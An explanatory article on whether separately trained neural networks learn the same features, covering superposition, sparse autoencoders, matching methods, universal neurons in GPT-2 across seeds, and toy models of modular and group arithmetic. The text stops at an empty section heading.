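# How universal learned features are across random seeds, model sizes and architectures

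## What it means for two networks to share a feature

In neural network research, universality is the degree to which separately trained networks learn the same features or mechanisms. Training starts from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. The seed sometimes also sets the order of the training data. Two networks whose training differs only in the seed usually perform about equally well, but their weights almost never match when compared one by one. Interpretability researchers, who study what trained networks compute internally, want to know whether such networks have learned the same things in different arrangements or have learned different things.

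Whether networks share features affects which research is worth doing. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, point out that if mechanisms recur across models, a detailed analysis of one model would apply to others, and researchers could compile something like a periodic table to consult for each new model. If the details differ every time, researchers learn little about the next model from long manual work on one, and their effort is better spent on automated tools.

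### Neurons, features and superposition

A transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. It begins as a list of numbers standing for the token. Each layer then computes something from it and adds the result back in, so at any depth the residual stream is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Attention layers move information between positions. Feed-forward layers work on each position separately, by the formula

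$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}.$$

Each row of $W_{\text{in}}$ belongs to one neuron. At each position, the neuron's activation is a single number, computed by taking the dot product of its row with the input $x$, adding a bias, and applying the nonlinear function $\sigma$. A common choice for $\sigma$ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The incoming weights determine which inputs activate the neuron, and the matching column of $W_{\text{out}}$ determines what the neuron adds to the residual stream.

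A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or, in an image model, "there is a curve at this angle here". Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to more than one feature. One neuron in the vision network InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

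The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction (a weighted combination of neurons) and letting the directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with three features in two dimensions, represented by unit vectors 120 degrees apart, so that any two have a dot product of −0.5. If only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, the dot products of the network's state with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which leaves the correct answer. If all three features are present with equal strength, the vectors cancel, and the network's state is the same as if none were present. The scheme therefore works as long as features rarely occur together.

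Polysemantic neurons can occur without superposition. If two features are each aligned with a separate neuron and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees in the plane of those neurons, each neuron responds to both features. The directions are still perpendicular, though, and no information is lost. Reversing the rotation restores one feature per neuron.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions that need not line up with neurons, researchers need a tool to find them. The usual one is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard form:

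$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

The encoder subtracts an offset from the activation vector $x$, takes the dot product of the result with each encoder vector, adds a bias and sets negative values to zero. The decoder multiplies each resulting number by a decoder vector and sums the products to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The decoder vectors form the dictionary. Each decoder vector, together with its encoder vector and activation, is called a latent.

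*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) uses "feature" only for the concept that a latent may stand for. The distinction between latents and features is worth keeping because researchers choose how many latents a dictionary has. Bricken and colleagues, for example, fitted dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents to a single layer of 512 neurons, but nobody knows how many features that layer holds.

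Something has to keep the sum short, or the autoencoder would use every direction on every input. The older method adds an L1 penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1.$$

The first term measures reconstruction error. The second adds a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of activation, which pushes most latents to zero but also shrinks every latent that stays active. Suppose a single latent with a decoder vector of length 1 should have activation $a$. Training then minimises $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = a - \lambda/2$. With $a = 3$ and $\lambda = 1$, the latent has activation 2.5 instead of 3.

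TopK autoencoders drop the penalty and train on reconstruction error alone. Their encoder keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher fixes the number of active latents directly. One weakness, described in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), is that a latent that stops reaching the top $k$ also stops receiving any training signal, and so "dies". Without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die in large dictionaries. They cut this to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million latents by giving the encoder a better starting point and adding a loss term that trains dead latents on whatever the live ones fail to reconstruct.

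### The universality claim and its four levels

The idea that networks converge on the same features is older than sparse autoencoders. Its best-known statement is the universality claim in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on image networks: "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". The essay's other two claims are that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions, and that weights connect features into circuits.

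"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" calls its three claims, including universality, deliberately speculative. It likens them to Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells in 1839, two of which held up while the third was badly wrong. The paper offers only anecdotal support for universality. Detectors for curves, and for boundaries between fine and coarse texture, appeared in several image networks of different design, but the paper leaves open whether such simple visual features are the exception or the rule.

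Gurnee and colleagues distinguish four levels at which networks can be the same. Functional universality means that networks behave the same way, for example by predicting the same next token. Algorithmic universality means that they reach their outputs by the same steps, so several transformers that have learned to sort strings would all have to use one sorting method. Representational universality means that they represent the same information, such as a token's absolute position in the text. Implementation universality means that they have matching individual parts, such as a neuron specialised for French.

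Two networks can agree at one of these levels and differ at another. For example, both can sort every string correctly but use different procedures, or both can represent position, one in a single neuron and the other across hundreds. Agreement at each of the four levels is also a matter of degree, since two components may match exactly or resemble each other only roughly.

### Reordering and rotation

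The obvious test, comparing neuron 17 of one network with neuron 17 of the other, is useless. Swap two neurons in a hidden layer, moving each one's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights along with it, and the next layer receives the same sum with its terms in a different order. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, write this with a permutation matrix $P$, a matrix that only reorders:

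$$W'_\ell = P W_\ell, \qquad b'_\ell = P b_\ell, \qquad W'_{\ell+1} = W_{\ell+1} P^{\top}.$$

If we reorder a hidden layer's neurons with a permutation matrix $P$ and apply $P^{\top}$ to the next layer's weights, the network computes exactly the same function, because the activation function $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately and $P^{\top}$ undoes $P$. A small network with three layers of 512 neurons has about $10^{3498}$ such reorderings, and only the seed determines which of them a training run reaches. Shuffling the latents of a sparse autoencoder likewise makes its weights look entirely different, although it contains the same features.

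The residual stream can be rotated as well as reordered. Layers read from it and write to it by matrix multiplication, so one can rotate the whole stream and adjust every matrix that touches it without changing the model's behaviour. The one complication is the normalisation step before each layer. In its common form, RMSNorm, this step divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, which is unchanged by rotation. It then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, and the result generally depends on whether the rotation comes before or after the gains. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, note that the neighbouring weight matrices can absorb the gains, which makes any rotation possible. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) shows that if the gains are left in place and differ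 for every coordinate, only reorderings and sign flips are possible.

In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) applied a random rotation to a trained model with about 200 million parameters. Its test loss, about 3.02, changed by less than the difference between two seeds. Training still seems to favour some coordinates. In a typical layer of their model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 residual-stream coordinates took on extreme values, which should not happen if all directions were equivalent. They provisionally attributed this to Adam, the training algorithm, which scales its updates coordinate by coordinate.

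Feed-forward neurons have no such rotational freedom. The function $\sigma$ acts on each neuron's value separately, so mixing two neurons' values before applying $\sigma$ gives a different result from mixing them afterward. Each neuron is therefore a well-defined unit, although the order of the neurons is arbitrary. A single residual-stream coordinate, by contrast, may have no meaning on its own.

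### Comparing by activations and by weights

One way round the arbitrary order is to compare what units do. Run both networks on the same text, write down each unit's activation at every position, and correlate the lists. For unit $i$ in one network and unit $j$ in the other, with activations $v^i$ and $v^j$, means $\mu$ and standard deviations $s$, the Pearson correlation is

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(v^i - \mu_i)(v^j - \mu_j)\big]}{s_i\, s_j}.$$

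Correlating activations requires no common coordinate system, and the networks may differ in size or design as long as their positions line up. But a high correlation can mislead. Olah and colleagues warn that a detector for fur and a detector for dog bodies would correlate strongly on ordinary photographs, even though they are importantly different features. The correlation also depends on which text is sampled. Two units that differ only on medical prose will look identical on a sample that contains none.

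The alternative is to compare weight vectors, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. Two units with nearly the same incoming weights compute nearly the same thing, so this comparison requires no data. However, both vectors must belong to the same coordinate system. Two autoencoders fitted to the same layer of the same network already share one, but comparing two separately trained networks requires first estimating the rotation between them. Theus and colleagues do this by solving the Procrustes problem, which means finding the rotation that brings one model's residual-stream weights as close as possible to the other's.

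The similarity threshold for counting a feature as shared is a convention. Paulo and Belrose use a cosine of 0.7, and require a feature's encoder and decoder vectors to both pass it and to match the same partner feature. The best match for a given vector among 32,768 random vectors in 768 dimensions has a cosine of only about 0.15. But real activations are not random directions, and fitting a rotation produces some similarity even when there is no real correspondence. Careful studies therefore measure a null baseline, which is the similarity that remains after shuffling or random rotation has destroyed any real correspondence.

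### One-to-one matching and nearest neighbours

A table of similarities still has to become a list of pairs. Suppose dictionary A has latents A1 to A3, dictionary B has B1 to B3, and the cosines are these:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| A2 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| A3 | 0.05 | 0.74 | 0.30 |

Nearest-neighbour matching takes the largest entry in each row. It matches A1 to B1 (0.95) and both A2 and A3 to B2 (0.75 and 0.74). All three features of A count as shared at a threshold of either 0.70 or 0.73.

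One-to-one matching uses each latent once and maximizes the total similarity. Pairing A2 with B2 leaves A3 with B3 at 0.30, for a total of 0.95 + 0.75 + 0.30 = 2.00. Pairing A2 with B3 instead leaves B2 for A3 and raises the total to 0.95 + 0.72 + 0.74 = 2.41, the highest of the six possible matchings. With a similarity threshold of 0.70, all three features count as shared. With a threshold of 0.73, only two do, because A2 is paired with B3 at 0.72 rather than with its closest counterpart, B2. Thousands of latents have too many possible matchings to check one by one, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one efficiently.

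Both counts are valid. Nearest-neighbour matching tests whether anything in B resembles a given latent of A, so several latents of A can match the same latent of B. The result also depends on which dictionary you start from. Starting from B, both B2 and B3 match A2, at 0.75 and 0.72, and the count at a threshold of 0.73 drops to two. One-to-one matching tests whether the two dictionaries correspond entry by entry. This is stricter, and awkward when the dictionaries differ in size, since a dictionary of 10,000 latents can supply partners for at most half of a dictionary of 20,000. A percentage of shared features means little without the matching rule and the threshold.

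### What can vary between the two sides

Studies of universality differ most in what they change:

- the autoencoder's seed, with the network and its activations held fixed;
- the model's seed, with design, size and data held fixed;
- the model's size, as between GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium;
- the model family, as between Llama and Gemma, which come from different developers and differ in several respects at once;
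- the architecture, meaning the basic design of the network, such as a transformer against a convolutional image network;
- the training data, as when one image network learns from photographs of objects and another from photographs of places.

Gurnee and colleagues regard a new seed as the smallest possible change to a model, so they treat the similarity between seeds as a rough bound on the similarity to expect under larger changes. By their measure, 1–5% of GPT-2 neurons recur across seeds. Changing the autoencoder's seed, by contrast, leaves the network unchanged. Even so, Paulo and Belrose found that two large dictionaries fitted to the same layer of the same model shared only 30% of their features. A low overlap between the dictionaries of two different networks may therefore come from the autoencoders and be only weak evidence that the networks differ.

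## Neurons compared across five training runs of GPT-2

Li, Yosinski and colleagues first directly tested whether separately trained networks learn the same units in *Convergent Learning* (2015). They trained several copies of one image network from different random starting weights and looked for units in different copies that activated on the same pictures. Some units had a clear one-to-one match and others had none, although a small group of units in one copy often corresponded to a small group in another. Gurnee and colleagues summarise the finding as networks learning the same low-dimensional subspaces but not the same basis vectors. A subspace is the set of all vectors that can be built from a given group of directions, so two networks can learn the same subspace while their individual units represent different directions within it.

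Gurnee and colleagues applied the one-to-one version of this test to language models. They used versions of GPT-2, a transformer OpenAI released in 2019, that Stanford researchers had retrained from five seeds in each of two sizes, small and medium. Within each size, the five runs have the same design and training text, so individual neurons should be most likely to recur across runs like these.

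### Correlation above a rotated baseline

GPT-2 medium has 24 layers of 4,096 feed-forward neurons, or 98,304 in all. Gurnee and colleagues used one of the five models, model a, as the reference. They ran all five on the same 100 million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and correlated every neuron in model a with every neuron in models b, c, d and e, regardless of layer. This required about 9.7 billion correlations for each pair of models. Storing the activations of just two models would have taken about 20 trillion numbers, so the program kept only running totals of each neuron's activations, their squares, and the products for each pair of neurons, then computed the correlations from those totals at the end.

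For each neuron of model a, "Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" records the highest correlation with any neuron in each other model. With 98,304 candidates, this maximum will be fairly high even if the neuron has no real counterpart, so the paper compares it with a null baseline. The baseline multiplies the activations of each layer in the other model by a random matrix, roughly a random rotation, so that each resulting unit is a random mixture of all the layer's neurons. If neurons were no more meaningful than arbitrary directions, a neuron of model a would correlate as strongly with these mixtures as with real neurons.

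The excess correlation of neuron $i$ is the difference between the two best matches, averaged over the other models:

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\big(\mathrm{best}_i(m) - \mathrm{base}_i(m)\big).$$

The sum is over the four other models. For each model $m$, $\mathrm{best}_i(m)$ is the neuron's highest correlation with any real neuron of that model, and $\mathrm{base}_i(m)$ is its highest correlation with any rotated unit. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5.

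A hypothetical neuron with an average best match of 0.90 and an average baseline of 0.30 has an excess of 0.60, so it passes. Another with a best match of 0.70 and a baseline of 0.35 has an excess of 0.35, so it fails, although 0.70 is a high correlation and the other models plainly contain somewhat similar neurons. "Not universal" in this study therefore covers everything from neurons with no counterpart to neurons with a fairly good one.

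### How many neurons pass

In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.27%) passed the test, though the paper reports 1.23%. Gurnee and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-2 small and on Pythia-160M, a model from a different family, trained by the research group EleutherAI.

| Model | Layers × neurons per layer | Training text | Share of neurons above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 24 × 4,096 | OpenWebText | 1.23% as printed |
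| GPT-2 small | 12 × 3,072 | OpenWebText | 4.16% |
| Pythia-160M | 12 × 3,072 | the Pile | 1.26% |

The figure for GPT-2 small is an outlier, and Gurnee and colleagues do not claim to understand it. They suggest that universal neurons may become rarer as models grow, but size cannot be the whole explanation, because Pythia-160M has exactly as many neurons as GPT-2 small and less than a third of its share of universal neurons. The gap might also come from differences in training text, in how the two models encode position, or in dropout (randomly switching off values during training), which only GPT-2 used. GPT-2 small also has more neurons with nearly the same weights as another neuron in the same model, which would be consistent with spare capacity.

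The 0.5 cut is a choice. Gurnee and colleagues say that no principled threshold exists, and the distribution has no obvious gap where one could be drawn. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, reran the test on GPT-2 small with three cuts. Three-quarters of the way through training, 11.33% of neurons had an excess above 0.4, 5.71% above 0.5 and 2.41% above 0.6. Each step of 0.1 roughly halves the count, so one could reasonably report 2% or 11% from the same data. Even with the loosest cut, almost nine neurons in ten fall below the threshold.

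A neuron's score depends little on which other run it is compared with. Gurnee and colleagues scored each neuron's best match in each of the four other models, then compared the highest score with the lowest. The difference averaged 0.049 across all neurons and 0.105 among the universal neurons. A neuron that recurs in one other run therefore usually recurs in all of them, which suggests that the matches are not accidents of particular pairs. The best match also tends to be at a similar depth in the other network.

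The measure compares whole neurons, so it can miss features that two networks share. Suppose a neuron in one run responds to French text and to citations, and a neuron in another responds to French text and to web addresses. Suppose also that each of the three features occurs on 1% of tokens, never together, and that a neuron's activation is 1 when it responds and 0 otherwise. The covariance of the two neurons is $0.01 - 0.02^2 = 0.0096$, and each has a variance of $0.02 - 0.02^2 = 0.0196$, so their correlation is 0.49. Subtracting any positive baseline leaves an excess below the 0.5 cutoff, so neither neuron counts as universal even though both networks have learned to represent French. The 1–5% figure is the share of neurons that are universal, and the share of features the networks have in common could be much higher.

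### What universal neurons respond to

Gurnee and colleagues compared each universal neuron with the other neurons in its layer and found that universal neurons usually have large weights. Training penalised large weights, so a neuron should keep them only if they reduce the prediction error enough to outweigh the penalty. Universal neurons also have strongly negative biases, which keep them inactive on most tokens.

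Universal neurons differ most clearly from the others in the values going into their activation function. For a typical non-universal neuron, these values form a bell curve, with a skew (lopsidedness) near 0 and a kurtosis (heaviness of the tails) near 3. Universal neurons have very high skew and kurtosis because their values are usually negative and occasionally very positive, as one would expect if each neuron responded to only one particular thing.

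To find out what that thing was, the researchers first inspected many neurons by hand and then wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test labels every token yes or no, for instance according to whether it contains a digit. The score of a test is the fraction of the neuron's variance that disappears once the label is known:

$$1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=0) + \beta\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(v)},$$

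where $v$ is the neuron's activation, $y$ the label and $\beta$ the share of tokens labelled yes. A score of 1 means that the label accounts for the activation completely, and 0 means that it is no help.

Most of the universal neurons they identified belong to a few families:

- Unigram neurons, the most common family, respond to one word or piece of a word. They are mostly in the first two layers. A subgroup responds to single letters and, more weakly, to tokens beginning with that letter. Eighteen of the 26 letters of the English alphabet have such a neuron above the 0.5 cut.
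- Previous-token neurons respond to the token before the current one, for example when it contains a comma. They are most common in layers 4 to 6.
- Position neurons respond to how far into the text the token is, whatever the token may be, and are concentrated in the first three layers.
- Syntax neurons respond to grammatical properties such as negation, plurals and verb forms, and occur at all depths.
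- Context neurons respond to a topic or type of text. Some respond to medical abstracts, some to text in languages other than English, and three separate neurons respond to places in Canada, Japan and Latin America.

The first and third families are a little surprising, since a transformer already receives each token's identity and position as input. Gurnee and colleagues think that the input vectors may be too small to hold all the information the model needs about each token, and that the early neurons extend them.

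Many of the universal neurons are near duplicates. The researchers counted 105 that respond to the marker at the beginning of a text. Each neuron is matched to its nearest neighbour in the other runs, so every duplicate can pass, and there are more universal neurons than distinct features. Few of the duplicates have the same weights, however. They may agree on common inputs and differ on rare ones, or the model may benefit from averaging several noisy versions of one signal.

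### What they do to the prediction

A neuron also affects later parts of the network, and the weights show some of this effect directly. The last step of GPT-2 multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding matrix to give each token in the vocabulary a score (a logit). Multiplying that matrix by a neuron's outgoing weights gives the neuron's direct effect on each token's score.

In the later layers, almost all universal neurons affect the scores of some recognisable set of tokens. Prediction neurons raise these scores, such as those of the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years. Suppression neurons lower them, for example for tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. Partition neurons split the vocabulary in two. One, for example, raises the scores of tokens that begin with a space and lowers the rest. Suppression neurons are most active when the next token belongs to the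 set they suppress. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a correction for cases where a token from the set, such as a year, is likely but uncertain.

The analysis also found a similarity that doesn't depend on matching individual neurons. Although only about one neuron in eighty has a close partner, the networks have a similar layout of neuron roles by depth. In all five runs of GPT-2 medium, prediction neurons become more common from about the middle of the network until the last layers, where suppression neurons outnumber them. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters show largely the same pattern.

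Two rarer roles do not concern particular tokens. One appears in a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium that has very large outgoing weights but almost no direct effect on the scores. It acts through the final normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by its standard deviation. The neuron adds a large vector in a direction that the unembedding matrix maps almost to zero. This raises the standard deviation, so normalisation shrinks everything else in the stream and the scores move closer together. For example, if two candidate tokens have scores 2 apart, their probabilities are 88% and 12%. Halving the gap changes these to 73% and 27%. The order is unchanged, but the prediction is less certain (it has higher entropy).

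Gurnee and colleagues confirmed the effect by fixing the neuron's activation at different values and comparing it with 20 random neurons from the last two layers. They also found a neuron that writes in nearly the opposite direction (cosine −0.886) and lowers entropy, and a similar pair in GPT-2 small. They caution that fixing a neuron's activation shows what it can do, which may not be what it normally does, and that in some cases a higher activation reduced entropy.

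The other role is to switch off attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. A head's attention over the available tokens must add up to 1, so the head cannot attend to nothing. But it can attend to the marker at the beginning of the text, from which it copies very little. In the median head of GPT-2 medium, the vector copied from that marker is 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens. Some neurons turn a head off by increasing its attention to the marker. When the researchers removed one such layer 4 neuron's contribution to the input of a head in layer 5, the head attended less to the marker and its output grew.

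### When they appear, and what removing them does

Nandan and colleagues studied when in training the shared neurons emerge. They computed excess correlations on 5 million tokens for the five runs of GPT-2 small at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 steps, which is 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through training.

| Training steps | Excess above 0.4 | Excess above 0.5 | Excess above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
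| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Most of the universal neurons exist by the first checkpoint, and the share hardly rises after the second. The study can't show how much earlier they appear, because it begins a quarter of the way through training. The shares are somewhat higher than the 4.16% that Gurnee and colleagues found for the same model size, but the procedures differ. Nandan and colleagues used a twentieth as much text and counted a neuron as universal with respect to one other model at a time, whereas Gurnee and colleagues averaged the excess across four other models.

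More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. In the last two layers the figure was above 90%, while the lower-middle layers had more turnover. Only about 5% of neurons were universal at any time, so chance alone would produce far less overlap between checkpoints. The set of neurons with counterparts in other seeds seems to form early in training and mostly stay the same afterward.

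The same study tested whether universal neurons matter by setting their outputs to zero and measuring the change in the model's predictions. Removing all the universal neurons changed the predictions substantially, and those in the first layer had by far the largest effect. This fits with the earlier finding that the first layers contain many neurons that respond to particular words, which all later layers depend on.

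Nandan and colleagues report that removing all the non-universal neurons changed the predictions very little. Taken literally, this would mean that GPT-2 small can do without about 95% of its feed-forward neurons, which is hard to believe. They mention "control" neurons when describing their method, and the result would be much less strange if these were a sample about as small as the universal group. Even then, the comparison would make the universal neurons look more important, because they have larger weights than average. Removing neurons with large weights should disturb a model more than removing the same number of ordinary ones, whether or not they have counterparts in other training runs. A control group matched for weight size would show how much of the effect comes from the neurons being universal.

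### Readable neurons without counterparts

Gurnee and colleagues took their low percentage as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for understanding most of what a network does. That was a common view in 2024, but several researchers challenged it in the autumn of 2026.

Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation, and the two are treated separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata helped write the 2020 essay that made the polysemantic neurons of InceptionV1 famous, and now thinks it misread them. In the new account, a neuron that seems to respond to unrelated things usually started with one thing and extended to the others by reasonable steps. One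 neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata describes the percentages as preliminary and says they depend on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as one thing.

A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more exact tests on a single model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many separate blocks of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of these neurons' activations to zero on each pass raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. The researchers also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Given a description, a second model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

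Other work approaches the question by looking at what neurons contribute. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, report that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. For example, one neuron in a Llama model is active both for a question about password-cracking software and for one about who wrote a Gospel. It looks polysemantic from its inputs, but in both cases it pushes the model toward the word "John". Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B account almost completely for how the model makes verbs agree with their subjects, which is as compact as an explanation built from sparse autoencoder latents. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues on more theoretical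 grounds that features overlap in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because overlap in both would create too much interference.

In reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures how many neurons a model needs at once. It allows the same 2.9% rise in loss and applies the test to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed on each token falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. An explanation that has to mention 286,000 neurons per token is not obviously simple, even if each neuron is readable. The reply does not test the 90% estimate, which inneratom-ai plans to do separately.

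None of these measurements compares neurons from separately trained networks. The 90% estimate and the descriptions by Tigges and colleagues each concern one model. Shone and Dunlap compare layers within a model. Their second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), compares a fine-tuned model with its base model, which is little evidence about independent training because the fine-tuned model started from the base model's weights. The reply covers many models but compares only how many neurons each one needs. The new results therefore do not contradict the 1–5% found in GPT-2.

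A neuron can be easy to interpret and still have no counterpart in another run. For example, when Cammarata trained versions of an image network across a 300-fold range of sizes, the small ones had a single neuron for cars where larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds of car. Suppose that there are four kinds, equally common and rare among all images, and that activations are either 0 or 1. The general car neuron then has a correlation of about $1/\sqrt{4} = 0.5$ with each of the specific ones. Once any baseline is subtracted, none of the five neurons counts as universal, even though it is clear what each responds to. Two networks of the same size trained from different seeds might also divide a subject differently, for instance one by country and the other by language. That would resemble the shared subspaces and differing units that Li and colleagues found in 2015.

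It is less clear whether this explains the unmatched neurons in GPT-2. If most of them were each dedicated to a single rare concept, their inputs should be skewed like those of the universal neurons, but Gurnee and colleagues found bell curves. However, Tigges and colleagues find that neurons in their model exert most of their influence through extreme activations, roughly the top and bottom 3%, and the extremes of a bell curve could also be meaningful. Running the excess-correlation test on several seeds of a recent model, with weak activations set to zero, would help settle the question. This would require training the model from scratch several times, and Gurnee and colleagues say they studied small models because of that expense.

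## Small networks trained on arithmetic whose algorithms are known

For some small networks trained on one mathematical operation, researchers can write down a candidate algorithm, list every feature it could use, and check which of those features each training run learned. This largely avoids a problem with comparing training runs of GPT-2. Nobody has a list of the features GPT-2 should contain, so researchers have to decide how similar two neurons must be to count as the same.

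### Adding with waves

In addition modulo a number $p$, results wrap around as on a clock face. Modulo 11, for example, 7 + 8 = 4. A network trained on this task receives $a$ and $b$ as arbitrary symbols and has to give the highest score to the correct answer $c$. Neel Nanda and others worked out how a one-layer transformer does this modulo 113. It uses waves at a few frequencies, with three steps for each frequency $k$:

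1. The embedding (the vector the network learns for each symbol) places the number $a$ on a circle at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/p$. It stores the cosine and sine of that angle, and does the same for $b$.
2. The network adds the two angles by multiplying these values. The cosine of the combined angle, $w_k(a+b)$, is the product of the two cosines minus the product of the two sines, and a similar identity gives its sine.
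3. The output weights give each possible answer $c$ the score $\cos w_k(a+b-c)$, and the scores for all frequencies add up.

If $p$ is prime, each cosine is 1 when $c$ is the right answer and less than 1 otherwise. Only the frequencies from 1 to $(p-1)/2$ are distinct.

Take 7 + 8 modulo 11. At frequency 1, neighbouring numbers are 32.7 degrees apart, so 7 is at 229.1 degrees and 8 at 261.8. The angles add up to 490.9 degrees, which is 130.9 after a full turn, exactly where 4 is. Now suppose that one seed produces network A, with frequencies 1 and 3, and another produces network B, with frequencies 2 and 5. These are their scores for each answer:

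| Answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | **4** | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.19 | 0.27 | −0.54 | 0.70 | **2.00** | 0.70 | −0.54 | 0.27 | 0.19 | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| Network B | 0.27 | −1.61 | 0.19 | −0.54 | **2.00** | −0.54 | 0.19 | −1.61 | 0.27 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Both networks output 4, by the same margin. They also give the same answer for every other sum, because the scores depend only on $a+b-c$. Only their second-ranked answers differ (3 and 5 for A, 9 and 10 for B). But waves of different frequencies have zero correlation over the full set of numbers, so correlating A's waves with B's would show no similarity.

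Both sets of frequencies suit the task equally well, because network B is network A with the numbers relabelled. Doubling every number modulo 11 keeps all the sums correct and turns frequency 1 into 2 and frequency 3 into 6, which gives the same cosine as frequency 5.

### From addition to other groups

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended this analysis from addition to group composition. A group is a set with an associative operation that combines any two elements into a third, an identity element that changes nothing, and an inverse for every element. Examples include addition modulo 113 and $S_5$, the 120 ways of reordering five items, where combining two means doing one after the other.

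The counterpart of a wave in other groups is an irreducible representation. A representation assigns a matrix $\rho(g)$ to each element $g$ so that multiplying the matrices mirrors combining the elements ($\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$). It is irreducible if it does not split into smaller independent blocks. For addition modulo a prime, the irreducible representations are the rotations of a circle, one for each frequency, plus a trivial one that assigns 1 to every element. $S_5$ has six besides the trivial one. The smallest, called sign, assigns +1 to reorderings made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. Two have 4 × 4 matrices (one is called "standard"), two have 5 × 5 and one has 6 × 6.

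The algorithm that Chughtai and colleagues propose looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ in the embeddings, multiplies them in the hidden layer to get $\rho(ab)$, and gives each answer $c$ the score

$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big) = \mathrm{tr}\,\rho(abc^{-1}).$$

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. It is largest when the matrix is the identity, which happens when $c = ab$. When the matrices are rotations, this is the same as the wave algorithm.

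They checked the account most closely in a feed-forward network with 128 hidden neurons, trained on $S_5$. The network's scores correlated at 0.51 with the traces predicted for the sign representation, 0.77 with those for the standard one and zero with those for the other four. The researchers counted a representation as learned if its correlation exceeded 0.005, but almost any cutoff would have selected the same two. Removing the $\rho(ab)$ part of the standard representation from the hidden layer raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.

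### What changes with the seed

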